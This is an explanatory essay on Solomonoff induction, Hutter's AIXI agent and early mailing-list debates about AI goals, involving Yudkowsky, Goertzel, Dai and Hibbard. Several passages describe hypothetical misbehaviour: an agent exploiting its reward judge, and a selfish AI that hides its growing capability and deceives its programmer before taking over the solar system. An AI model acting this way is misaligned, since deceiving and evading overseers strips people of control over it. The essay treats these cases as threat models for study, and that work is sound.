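# How the compression view of intelligence shaped early thinking about AI goals and safety

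## Prediction, compression and the ideal agent AIXI

The compression view of intelligence holds that intelligence is the ability to predict data, and so to compress it without loss, or at least that this ability measures intelligence. Lossless compression re-encodes data in fewer bits so that a decoder can recover the original exactly, as with a zip file. The view goes back to the 1960s, when Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each tied the simplicity of a piece of data to the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Around 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter used their work to define an ideal agent, AIXI, which combines perfect prediction with the pursuit of reward. Over the next decade the people who took this theory most seriously shared email lists, conferences and sometimes funding with the first people to worry about the goals of very capable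 machines, and much of their argument used the theory's terms.

### Why predicting and compressing are the same task

A compressor saves space by giving short codes to likely symbols and long codes to unlikely ones. In Claude Shannon's information theory, a symbol with predicted probability p takes −log2 p bits to encode, so a letter with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit. Someone who knows only the alphabet can do no better than give each letter a probability of 1/26, and each letter then takes 4.7 bits.

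Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor that produces output of almost exactly this length. Matt Mahoney, who wrote the PAQ family of compression programs, describes the method in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (last updated in 2009). The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. Before each symbol, the predictor divides the current interval among the possible next symbols in proportion to their probabilities. The coder keeps the piece for the symbol that actually comes next, then repeats the process. The final interval's width equals the probability that the predictor gave to the whole text.

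Suppose a predictor gives "t" a probability of 1/8 at the start of a text, "h" 1/2 after "t", and "e" 1/2 after "th". The word "the" then has an interval of width 1/32, and 5 bits are enough to specify a point inside it. At 4.7 bits a letter, the word would take about 14 bits. The decoder runs an identical copy of the predictor, divides the interval the same way, and finds which piece contains the point. The two copies must produce exactly the same probabilities. Mahoney thinks this is why people cannot compress text even though they predict it well, because no two people hold exactly the same probabilities and one person's change from day to day.

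A compressor can also be used as a predictor. If it encodes a text in L bits, we can treat 2^(−L) as the probability of that text and compare possible continuations by how many bits each would add. Better prediction therefore means shorter files, and the shortest average code comes from a model that matches the true frequencies of the source. Mahoney applied this to English in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999). In 1951, Shannon had asked people to guess the successive letters of a text, and from their guesses he estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Mahoney later used simulations to estimate a figure of about 1. The best compression programs of 2008 needed about 1.5, according to Shane Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), written under Hutter's supervision. On this reading, the half-bit gap between programs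 and people measured the knowledge the programs still lacked about grammar, the world and how an argument develops.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, the question-and-answer page of a competition that Hutter funds, gives the example of a thousand digits that begin 14159. They look random, and a reader who sees no pattern can neither shorten them nor guess the next one. Recognising them as digits of π makes both possible, because a short program can compute π.

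The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. Program length depends on the language, so the definition fixes a reference machine, meaning the universal computer or programming language used to measure length. Legg compares two C programs. One prints an endless row of ones and fits on a single short line, while the other prints the digits of π and is at least ten times as long. Both sequences are still very simple compared with a typical string. There are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n−10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand n-bit strings has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

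Changing the reference machine shifts K by at most a constant, because any program in one language will run in another if it is preceded by an interpreter, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on the string. The constant can be large compared with the data, though, and later critics emphasized this.

No program can compute K, and Mahoney gives a short proof. Suppose one could. Then a second program could go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first one whose complexity reaches some threshold. This second program has a fixed length, apart from the few bits that state the threshold. If the threshold is well above that length, the program prints a string that, by definition, no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. K can still be approximated from above. Finding a shorter program for a string lowers the known upper bound on its complexity,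 but there is no general way to tell whether an even shorter one exists. Every ordinary compressor provides such an upper bound.

### Solomonoff's universal predictor

A predictor that learns from data needs some assignment of probabilities to start from, before any data has come in. Solomonoff's proposal, the universal prior, was to feed the reference machine random coin flips as its program and ask how likely it is that the output begins with the string x. Any particular program of length ℓ turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so the answer is a sum:

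M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Each additional bit in a program's length halves its contribution to M(x). The shortest program usually contributes much of the total, and M(x) is never less than 2^(−K(x)). The predicted probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x). This method, called Solomonoff induction, in effect discards every program that the data has contradicted and averages the predictions of the rest, giving shorter programs more weight.

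Legg illustrates the idea with the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7. The rule "odd numbers" gives 9 as the next term, but 2n−1 + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4) fits the same four numbers and gives 33. Both rules remain under consideration, which Legg traces to Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the facts. The simpler rule gets more weight, in line with Ockham's razor.

The main result about this method is a convergence theorem that Solomonoff published in 1978. It applies to any stream of bits generated by a computable random process μ. The error at each step is the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities of the next bit, averaged over the streams that μ might produce. Solomonoff proved that the sum of these errors over an infinite future is at most (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that specifies μ (some versions add a constant that depends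 on the reference machine). If that program is 1,000 bits long, the bound is about 347. At most about 35,000 steps can then have an average squared error above 0.01, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.1 in the probability, but the theorem doesn't limit how late those steps can occur.

The proof can be explained in terms of file size. Up to a constant factor, the universal prior is a weighted mixture of all computable processes, in which the true process μ has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)). A compressor that uses the mixture therefore needs at most K(μ) bits more than one designed for μ, however long the data runs. Since each poor prediction wastes some bits, this limit also bounds the total loss from poor predictions.

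The guarantee holds only if the process is computable and the stream does not react to the predictions. In addition, no computer can evaluate M(x) exactly, however fast it is. That would require knowing which programs eventually print x, and because of the halting problem, no general procedure can distinguish programs that run forever without printing x from those that are merely slow. Running more programs for longer raises an estimate of M(x) towards its true value, but there is no way to tell how large the remaining error is. So no machine can carry out Solomonoff induction, but it serves as a standard for judging real predictors.

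### From predictor to agent

Hutter extended Solomonoff's passive predictor into an agent that can act. He published the idea in April 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* and gave a more accessible account in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003).

The agent interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle, it outputs an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. In chess, the observations are board positions, and the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The agent's task is to maximize its total reward over a lifetime of m cycles.

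If the agent knew the probability of each response from its environment, it could calculate the best action. It would lay out every possible future as a tree, weight each branch by its probability, assume that it will choose well at every later step, and take the first action with the highest expected total reward. In Legg's example, a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the player should always guess one. If each coin lands heads four times in five, two heads come up 64 per cent of the time, and the best guess is two.

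Real agents do not know these probabilities, and here Hutter made the same move as Solomonoff. He treated every program as a possible environment, one that takes in actions and puts out observations and rewards, and gave a program q of length ℓ(q) the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)). Programs that conflict with the agent's history drop out. AIXI is the agent that plans with this mixture in place of the true probabilities. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote the simplest version in one line:

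```
a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m}
      [r_k + … + r_m] · Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1 r_1 … o_m r_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))
```

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all environment programs that, run on the reference machine U with these actions, would produce exactly the past that has occurred and one particular future. The square bracket holds the reward in that future. In each cycle until the end of the agent's life, the alternating sums average over what the environment might do and the maxima pick the agent's best action. In the coin game, AIXI would begin without knowing that there are coins or that a correct guess earns a reward, and would learn both by eliminating programs that don't match what it has observed.

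According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is the best possible agent in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, although others may do better in a particular environment. This is true almost by construction, since the average uses the same weights as the agent. Hutter also proved that no other agent can match AIXI in every environment and beat it in at least one. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, he wrote that he expected a stronger claim to hold, that AIXI is universally optimal, but admitted that no simple bound like Solomonoff's carries over to agents. AIXI's performance also depends on the reference machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites work showing that, with a badly chosen prior, AIXI may never come to act optimally.

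One of Hutter's examples shows what goes wrong when a predictor starts to act. An agent faces two unmarked doors. One leads to a heaven of constant reward and the other to a hell with none, and the agent cannot go back. Whatever policy the agent follows, there is a version of this world in which it picks the wrong door, so no agent can do well in both versions. An AIXI that ended up in hell would soon predict its unbroken run of zero rewards almost perfectly, but its total reward would still be nil. Solomonoff's predictor loses only a few bits when it guesses badly, whereas an agent can lose all its future reward through one bad action.

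AIXI is incomputable because the universal prior it uses is incomputable, so Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXItl. It considers only agent programs of at most l bits that respond within t computing steps per cycle. Each program must output an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXItl admits a program only if it finds a formal proof, up to some maximum length, that the program's estimate is never too high. In every cycle it runs all the admitted programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. The computing time per cycle grows as t · 2^l. For programs of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, the factor 2^l is around 10^301. A far rougher approximation of AIXI has run on real computers. It predicts with a method borrowed from data compression and plans by sampling possible futures. Hutter reported in 2012 that it had learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified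 poker and a version of Pacman by trial and error, without being given the rules.

### The reward comes from outside

AIXI receives its reward as an input, through the same channel as its observations, and has to work out what earns reward just as it works out everything else about the environment. Hutter explained that he chose this design because humans will eventually be the agent's environment, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". When he later imagined a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, he suggested a reward that combined the robot's own condition, such as its battery level, with praise and punishment from teachers.

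The theory therefore gives no basis for calling one goal better or more intelligent than another. An AIXI rewarded for winning at chess and one rewarded for losing run the same formula with the same prior, and are equally competent. The theory also does not directly show how such an agent would treat people. In 2012 Hutter still considered it largely unexplored whether pure reward maximisers would turn out friendly, egoistic or murderous. He thought a formal theory at least made it possible to address the question with proofs.

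The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton has proposed that everything we mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) relaxes that assumption and gives AIXI-like agents a general class of utility functions, which assign a value to whole histories. This widens the range of goals the theory can describe, but someone still has to pick one, and the theory gives no basis for choosing. Most of the early safety argument about AIXI grew out of this gap, including the worry that an agent built to maximise a signal might take control of the signal.

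### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who cite this body of theory often have different claims in mind, and the differences matter for safety.

Mahoney used the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in typed conversation, to argue that compression measures intelligence. A machine that could compute the probability of any string of text could also compute the probability of any answer given a question, by dividing the probability of the question and answer together by that of the question alone. It could then reply just as a person would. Legg accepted the link between compression and prediction but was unsure whether a powerful compressor could easily be turned into a general-purpose AI. He pointed out that what a young child knows about handling the world is of little use for compressing an encyclopedia. He also objected to another test, based on predicting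 sequences, because a system might score very highly on prediction and still be helpless once it had to interact with anything. The same objection applies to compression.

Hutter claims that an ideal agent combines a predictor with a reward maximiser. Compression covers only the prediction half of this design, since a file compressor does no planning. The Hutter Prize page lists compression and utility maximisation as separate key concepts for a formal definition of intelligence. Mahoney did not always separate them. Under the heading "Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence", he wrote that Hutter had proved that optimal behaviour is equivalent to compressing one's observations, and that the optimal agent guesses that the shortest program consistent with its history controls the environment. That goes beyond what Hutter had shown. AIXI averages over all the consistent programs instead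 of relying on the shortest alone. Even a perfect model of the environment also does not determine what an agent should do in it, since the two chess players, one trying to win and the other to lose, could compress their observations equally well.

The remaining claim is that compression is itself a worthy goal, for a machine and perhaps for anyone. Its best-known advocate is the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed that an agent should reward itself for compression progress, the number of bits it saves when it learns to compress its past data better. Neither of the other claims supports this one. Compression can be a good measure of intelligence without being worth pursuing for its own sake, and AIXI models its environment only because good models help it get reward.

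Someone who accepts only that compression measures intelligence can regard an excellent compressor as harmless, since all it does is predict. Accepting Hutter's account of the ideal agent raises the questions of where the reward comes from and what the agent will do to get it. Someone who thinks compression is a worthwhile goal in itself may think the problem of giving a machine good goals is already half solved. People on the same email list could hold any of these views, so they could start a debate about safety from very different assumptions.

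### The people involved

In the 2000s, work on the theory was centered at IDSIA, the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence near Lugano in Switzerland, where Schmidhuber led the research. Hutter worked there after his Munich paper, and Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, wrote his thesis there on grants from the Swiss National Science Foundation. He thanked the foundation for backing "blue-sky research" of a kind many funders avoid. The group was small, and its work was far from mainstream AI. Legg wrote in 2008 that few academics knew of AIXI, but that it had excited people looking for new routes to general-purpose AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI). He added that even some of them were confused about it.

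Many of those people met on the AGI list, an email list where programmers and theorists compared designs for thinking machines. Mahoney argued there for compression as a measure of progress. SL4, a list with some of the same members, focused more on the consequences of machines smarter than humans. Its central figure was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer who from about 2001 used the name Friendly AI for the project of building a very capable AI whose goals are good for humanity. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit founded in 2000 and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, ran that project. The institute criticised the Swiss work, but an award in its name also went to the measure of machine intelligence that Legg and Hutter derived from AIXI.

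## Early warnings and the mailing-list argument over AIXI, 1985 to 2006

Ray Solomonoff, who devised the universal prior, also made an early attempt to forecast when machines would surpass people. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) listed six milestones that AI had yet to reach. The first was a general theory of problem solving, which he thought might take 1 to 50 years. The second was a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, the third was one that could read almost any English text and learn from it, and the fourth was one that could solve problems about as well as a person in fields such as mathematics and science. The fifth was a machine with the capacity of the whole computer science community, and the sixth was one with many times that capacity. His estimated intervals put the last milestone between the early 2020s and the 2070s.

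He modelled the final stage with two equations. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1, and R is the yearly spending on AI computers:

dc/dt = R·x and d(ln x)/dt = A·c

The first equation makes the community grow with the money spent and with what the money buys. In the second, computing gets cheaper faster when more researchers, human or artificial, work on it. Solomonoff set A at (ln 2)/4, about 0.17, so that the human community alone would double the computing power per dollar every four years. Together the equations give

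dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because growth depends on the square of c, the community becomes infinite after a finite time, however little anyone spends. If R is 1, meaning that a year's spending buys the equivalent of the human community at the starting price, this takes 4.6 years. If R is 0.01, it takes 21.5 years, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff didn't expect the community to actually become infinite, since equations like these usually break down before that point. But he thought an R of 0.1 could plausibly produce at least a hundredfold expansion in about 11 years.

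He worried about how people would cope. He asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year. People had handled nuclear energy badly even with decades to think about it. He hoped intelligent machines would help by explaining each new technology and predicting the results of social action. He said almost nothing about what the machines might try to achieve.

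Publishing a prediction can change what happens, and sometimes any one of several predictions would come true if announced. Solomonoff imagined two such predictions, one in which many people are hurt and another in which nobody is. He suggested giving the predictor "ethical guidelines" for choosing between them, or leaving the choice to a human intermediary. Both would be accurate, so accuracy can't be the basis for choosing. Even a machine that only predicts therefore needs some values once people act on its output. Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that predictions don't affect the data.

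### Friendly AI and the mind of many parts

By 2000 a few people were discussing machines' goals directly. In *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, Yudkowsky (2000) described a worry of Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that a machine asked to settle the Goldbach conjecture, an old problem about prime numbers, might wipe out humanity as a precaution. Yudkowsky thought Minsky had only got as far as noticing that a machine can undermine its real goal while pursuing a means to it.

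Yudkowsky's own answer, the nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), dealt with any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans. He expected such systems to improve far beyond human level, perhaps quickly, so he ruled out any safeguard that relied on the machine having limited intelligence or false beliefs. Ideally, the AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers had defined "friendly" wrongly. In one of the endorsements at the front, Ben Goertzel, chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. Two years later, he and Yudkowsky were arguing about whether anyone needed such a theory before building an AI.

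Yudkowsky's account of intelligence was far from the compression view. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he called intelligence "the complex expression of a complex set of principles" and compared the mind to a body. A heart doesn't help an animal hunt the way claws do, but the animal can't function without it. He thought a mind likewise consists of specialised, interdependent parts, none of which is the essence of the whole.

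He blamed many of AI's past failures on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence as a few equations explain motion. Knowing that a bicycle is made of atoms doesn't tell anyone which atoms to use or where to put them. His examples of supposed master principles included "induction", which Solomonoff's theory formalises. He still considered prediction important, and made it the second of four increasingly demanding tests of how well a mind's model fits the world. The first was merely registering what is there. The third was choosing between futures, and the fourth was working backwards from a desired result to the actions that would bring it about.

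This was an objection to using a simple principle as the design for a mind. It left open whether a simple formula could define the standard for judging minds, which was Hutter's aim. The two positions are compatible, and Yudkowsky drew on both in later messages. He called AIXI "very simple and beautiful" but insisted that its simplicity made its faults easy to see.

### AIXI reaches the mailing lists

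In April 2002 Hutter posted a link to his first AIXI paper on an email list and said he would welcome discussion. The next day Wei Dai (2002), in *Re: decision theory papers*, raised a problem with the reward. In Hutter's model the environment hands out rewards, so something in the environment has to judge what the agent has done. Dai wrote that unless this judge is as intelligent as the agent, the agent can exploit weaknesses in the judging and collect reward without achieving anything, which he compared to drug abuse. Assuming a sufficiently clever judge only moves the problem elsewhere.

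Dai wanted to put the evaluation inside the agent and define its objectives in terms of the state of the world. An agent that cares only about what it receives can't represent ordinary human concerns such as what happens after one's death. He expected this approach to be very hard, because it would require a theory of the internal states of arbitrary programs, and hardly any existed. Dai later recalled that Hutter never answered, although Hutter wrote elsewhere that clever agents might manipulate their human teachers.

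Most of the discussion on the AGI list was about computing power. Hutter kept a selection of the comments on his website under the title *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*. One subscriber welcomed the theory as a formal version of his already held belief that a general solution to the problem of intelligence exists only for a machine with infinite resources. Another liked the work but found it "subtly misleading" because it left important assumptions unstated and drew attention away from things that deserved a more critical look.

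In the longest comment, one subscriber explained that AIXItl, the computable version, would provably be as intelligent as any other program up to a given length, within constant factors. This was of little use to someone who wanted to build an AI, the subscriber wrote, because the constants cover the time spent trying every other possible program before finding the best one. A more optimistic subscriber replied that the exponential computing time could be short enough in practice to allow human-level AI on silicon. That is hard to believe for AIXItl itself, given how fast its computing time grows, though a different algorithm inspired by the theory might do much better.

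None of these comments deals with how the agent would treat people. The subscribers were assessing AIXI as a possible route to a thinking machine, and on that question the sceptics had the stronger case. Yudkowsky used AIXI for a different purpose. Hutter's fuller account of the theory is dated 17 January 2003, and that year Yudkowsky told the AGI list that he had found a flaw in AIXI that would remain even with unlimited computing power.

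### A game that AIXItl should lose

Before revealing the flaw, Yudkowsky described it in general terms. He wrote that AIXItl would fail at a task that was physically possible, intuitively fair and similar to important situations in the real world, and that people could solve it by a kind of rational thought AIXItl could not carry out. Only reward would count as success, so nobody could blame the failure on the agent having the wrong goals.

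Shane Legg tried to guess the answer, suggesting that the agent might receive a series of mathematical statements, some of them like Kurt Gödel's, and earn a reward for each one it correctly judged true or false. A Gödel statement is, in effect, a claim that a particular formal system cannot prove that very statement. The physicist Roger Penrose had argued that people, unlike machines, can see the truth of such statements. Legg correctly suspected that his guess was "too Penrose like".

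Yudkowsky answered that Gödel had shown only that if a formal system is consistent, its Gödel statement is true and the system can't prove it. The system can prove this conditional claim, but nobody can deduce from within the system that it is consistent. Mathematicians believe it is consistent by induction, because no one has yet found a contradiction. AIXItl is at least as good at induction as any person who fits within its limits on program length and running time.

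In Yudkowsky's account of the contest, AIXItl would begin by inferring something like the ordinary rules of proof. As soon as it lost reward on a Gödel statement, it would move to a more complicated system that got such statements right. A human contestant might learn that these self-referring statements are usually true, get into the habit of saying so, and then fail to notice one about their own judgements, which their saying "true" would make false. Yudkowsky expected AIXItl to win by a wide margin, so his objection was to how the agent turns predictions into decisions, not to the theory's account of prediction.

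The task was a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Suppose the players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, yet two defectors do worse than two cooperators. If the players are identical copies in identical situations, such as two runs of the same simulated person, a player may conclude that the copy is thinking the same thoughts and will reach the same decision. Only 3–3 and 1–1 are then possible, so the player cooperates.

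AIXI has trouble with this reasoning because its formula separates the agent from its environment. The environment programs it considers take its actions as inputs and don't model how those actions are chosen. The LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* calls this separation a Cartesian barrier, after Descartes's separation of mind and body. Sensory data and actions pass through the barrier, but everything else about the agent lies outside the world it models.

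A copy of the agent, however, lies inside that world. To predict it exactly, AIXI would need an environment program that computes what AIXI does, but none exists because AIXI is incomputable. AIXItl is computable, but it runs too slowly to fit within the time limit for the programs it considers. Even if those programs were only 10 bits long, running the copy would take about a thousand times longer than the limit. People can't simulate their own brains either, but they can recognise that another player is the same as they are without working out every step. Yudkowsky said he had noticed this problem as soon as he read AIXI's definition. He called the general class of problem "Golden correlations" and had explained it to only two people.

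AIXI can still consider the possibility that the other player's move always matches its own, but it has to treat the match as an unexplained fact about the environment. Suppose it gives this possibility a probability p and otherwise thinks the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, whatever AIXI does. With the payoffs above, the expected reward is 1.5 + 1.5p for cooperating and 3 − 2p for defecting, so AIXI cooperates only if p is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. Someone who knows that the other player is a copy can set p close to 1 from the start.

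The example has limits. If the copies play many rounds and always see the same things, they will always make the same move. "The other player does what I do" is a very short program that fits this history, so AIXI could well learn to cooperate, even though it had misunderstood why the moves matched. The difficulty is more serious in a single game, where there is no record to learn from, or when the copies have had different experiences.

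Goertzel replied that he did not see the claimed class of problems and did not believe it existed. There was good reason for doubt, since Hutter had claimed that his agent behaves optimally in any computable environment and had given prisoner problems as an example. According to the list's standard summary of AIXItl, no program within its limits could do much better. A simulated person small and fast enough to fit those limits would be such a program, yet Yudkowsky expected that person to score higher than AIXItl.

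Both claims can be true, because they are about different comparisons. Hutter's guarantees compare agents that face the same environment. In the copy game the person plays against a person and AIXItl plays against AIXItl, so the environment changes with the contestant. The example shows that Hutter's theorems leave out a situation that any program running on more than one computer could face, but it doesn't refute any of them. Whether the contest counts as fair depends partly on an older dispute in decision theory. Some philosophers hold that defecting is rational even against a copy, since one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Yudkowsky's rule that only reward counts favours the cooperator, but a supporter of defection could reply that the rule rewards contestants for having a cooperative opponent.

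Later discussion on LessWrong, the forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, divided along similar lines. One commenter accused him of judging minds by a few hand-picked games, when other games would penalise the features he wanted. Another replied that the Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard introduction to problems of cooperation. The LessWrong post *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* describes a problem for AIXItl that involves no copies of the agent. A player sees a random-looking string, presses one of two buttons, and then sees a second string that a standard scrambling function turns into the first. One button always pays a dollar. People ignore the strings and take the money, but AIXItl tries to account for everything it observes, and each round adds random data that no short program can reproduce.

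A commenter on a LessWrong post also titled *The Problem with AIXI* reported having discussed the agent's missing self-model with Hutter. According to the commenter, Hutter expected an agent to learn about itself by watching its own actions through a camera, much as people see their own hand holding a pen. The commenter added that this might not cover the hardware that produces and stores the actions. Hutter's defence is a reasonable answer to the worry that AIXI would never discover it has a body, but it does little to answer the copy game, which depends on the hardware the camera may miss.

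The example eventually led to mathematical work. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (2014), LaVictoire, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and colleagues studied programs that can read each other's code before they play. Such programs can cooperate after proving that the other will do the same, even if they are not copies. The paper made precise a kind of reasoning that Yudkowsky could only illustrate in 2003.

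### Goertzel and the acid test

By 2003 Goertzel was building an AI system called Novamente, and the same thread turned to whether he should be. In Yudkowsky's summary of Goertzel's position, programmers could start with an informal theory and learn how to make an AI moral by raising a young one, giving it feedback and correcting it. Goertzel called this almost a good summary but said it made him sound too certain. He was open to needing a systematic theory of AI morality, but he didn't know whether one was possible yet and expected to find out by experimenting with working systems. He thought mathematical theory would become really useful only if it developed alongside those systems. Legg, by his account, expected more from the mathematics.

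Yudkowsky replied that some mistakes do not show up in experiments until it is too late. In his example, a programmer believes that all morality rests on rational self-interest and that an AI can improve only gradually, and so builds a completely selfish AI. While the AI is weak, it depends on the programmer for most of its information, and the programmer can punish it. It therefore cooperates out of self-interest, and its behaviour confirms the programmer's theory.

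To teach the AI why cooperation is beneficial, the programmer also has to explain deception, since many forms of cooperation guard against it. Eventually the AI becomes intelligent enough to see that it would gain more by turning people into raw material for computers than by trading with them. It hides how capable it has become, gives the programmer an appealing theory of a shared economy, and offers to design a better antibiotic if it may experiment with protein synthesis. A year later it has converted the solar system into computing hardware. Yudkowsky thought this last stage would take much less than a year, and chose a year only because he knew Goertzel expected slower progress.

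Yudkowsky used AIXI to test people's judgement about safety. He complained that whenever he found a flaw in an informal design, its author could say that the finished system would have an extra feature to fix it. AIXI has no unspecified features, which ruled out that reply. He called it an "acid test" for intuitions about safety. If a builder's training strategy would lead AIXI to wipe out humanity and the builder hadn't noticed, he took the oversight as evidence against the builder's judgement. He asked Goertzel to accept such a failure as a "practice loss", meaning that Goertzel could keep working on Novamente but would admit that he wasn't yet ready to build something smarter than people.

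Goertzel declined. He hadn't thought hard about AIXI and was writing quickly between other jobs. He thought that what he noticed about AIXI in a few spare moments was little indication of what his team would notice in a system they understood far better. He agreed that AI morality was deep and difficult, and that the silent failure Yudkowsky described could happen, but he had not seen even a rough estimate of its probability in Yudkowsky's published work.

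Yudkowsky had the stronger argument on the central point. Goertzel proposed to learn from experiments whether a theory was necessary. But a selfish AI that benefits from cooperating and a benevolent AI can behave identically while the programmers hold power over them, so more experiments of the same kind would not tell them apart. AIXI is a clear example, because it chooses its actions only to maximise expected reward and would treat its teachers well only while doing so increased that reward.

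He was much less convincing about how likely the disaster was. He admitted that his main conclusions rested on a large body of unpublished theory, including a claim that a moral AI would need a "critical string" of information too long to arise by chance. He proposed that Goertzel check the conclusions that could be explained briefly, such as the one about the copy game, and use them to judge how likely the rest were to be correct. But being right about a puzzle in decision theory does not show that someone is right about how AI projects turn out. His other evidence was that every mistake about AI morality he had come across could be extended into a silent failure. This shows only that silent failure is possible, which Goertzel had already granted.

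The acid test has a similar weakness. A builder who can't find the danger in AIXI has a gap in understanding, but failing the test doesn't show whether the builder's own system shares the danger. Goertzel's plan was reasonable if progress was going to be slow, because experimenters would then have a chance to catch an early, clumsy attempt at deception. They would get no warning if an AI went from obedient to unstoppable very quickly, and neither side could show how fast progress would be.

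### Hibbard, happiness and the smiley faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought an AI's goals should come from reinforcement. In a 2001 journal article he proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result of this learning into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Those machines would experience human happiness as reward and learn to predict and promote it.

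In May 2003 he sent the AGI and SL4 lists a four-point critique of the Singularity Institute's approach. He said the institute neglected politics, since corporations and governments would own the most powerful AIs and give them values such as profit or military victory. He also said its guidelines did not rigorously define key words, including "good" and "mistaken". His third point was that only a superintelligent AI could apply the institute's definition of friendliness, so the definition gave no guidance for the AI's early learning. Finally, he argued that the institute treated intelligence as Bayesian reasoning, the updating of probabilities on evidence, when learning from reinforcement was more fundamental.

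Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, conceded that the theory was incomplete and said he was working on it. He disagreed with Hibbard about the politics. He feared accidents more than bad intentions, and thought that anyone trying to build an AI to serve a company's profits would lack the understanding to control it. He considered very large computers dangerous for a similar reason, because people might use them to produce an AI by brute force without knowing how it worked, and nobody could produce friendliness that way. He also reversed Hibbard's account of reinforcement learning and Bayesian reasoning, saying that the first emerges from the second. A year after warning against attempts to reduce intelligence to a single process, he defended one principle as the basis of all sound reasoning. That put him closer to Solomonoff and Hutter than his earlier paper suggests,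 at least about how a mind should form beliefs.

Hibbard (2003) replied the next day under the same subject line and explained why he would start with something as simple as happiness. A baby, he argued, loves its mother because of warmth, milk, touch and smiles, and as its mind develops, those simple values become connected to a detailed understanding of her as a person. He expected an AI that began with simple measures of human happiness to develop in the same way, towards a model of what makes people happy over the long term. He therefore thought safety should be ensured through the AI's values, while its learning and reasoning needed only to be accurate and efficient. He still wanted government regulation, which he compared to that of nuclear power.

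The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter on AI for a book about global catastrophes. It quoted Hibbard's 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure. The chapter told a much-repeated story in which the US Army trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs, but the network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead. Yudkowsky then asked whether a superintelligent machine with Hibbard's hard-wired values would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

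Hibbard objected that a machine able to take over a galaxy would surely not mistake a smiley face for a person. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that calling the machine stupid assumes that it is trying to do what its programmers meant. "The AI *is* the code", he wrote, so it doesn't review its program and reject any mistakes it finds. He argued that nobody can teach a young AI that molecular smiley faces don't count, because it can't make them yet, and that by the time it can, the programmers' frowns are too few to matter.

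Yudkowsky's second reply, of 12 June 2006, distinguished two abilities that Hibbard's objection had treated as one. A computer can tell two pictures apart just by checking whether their data is identical, but sorting pictures into good and bad requires information that isn't in the pictures. In his example, the training data has three human smiles marked as good and twelve other things (dogs, cats, boats and a car) marked as bad. The AI later encounters eighteen new things, including two human smiles, three smiley faces, and some galaxies and nanofactories. Under one rule, only the two human smiles count as good, while under another, the three smiley faces do too. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, and making the AI more intelligent doesn't change one rule into the other.

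The two rules are like the two formulas that fit Legg's sequence 1, 3, 5, 7. Solomonoff's method would favour the rule with the shorter program, which might be the one about smile-shaped patterns. In ordinary prediction, new data soon corrects such a mistake. But here the rule defines the AI's goal, and if nobody can correct the AI once it starts making smiley faces, it will never receive the data that would count against the rule.

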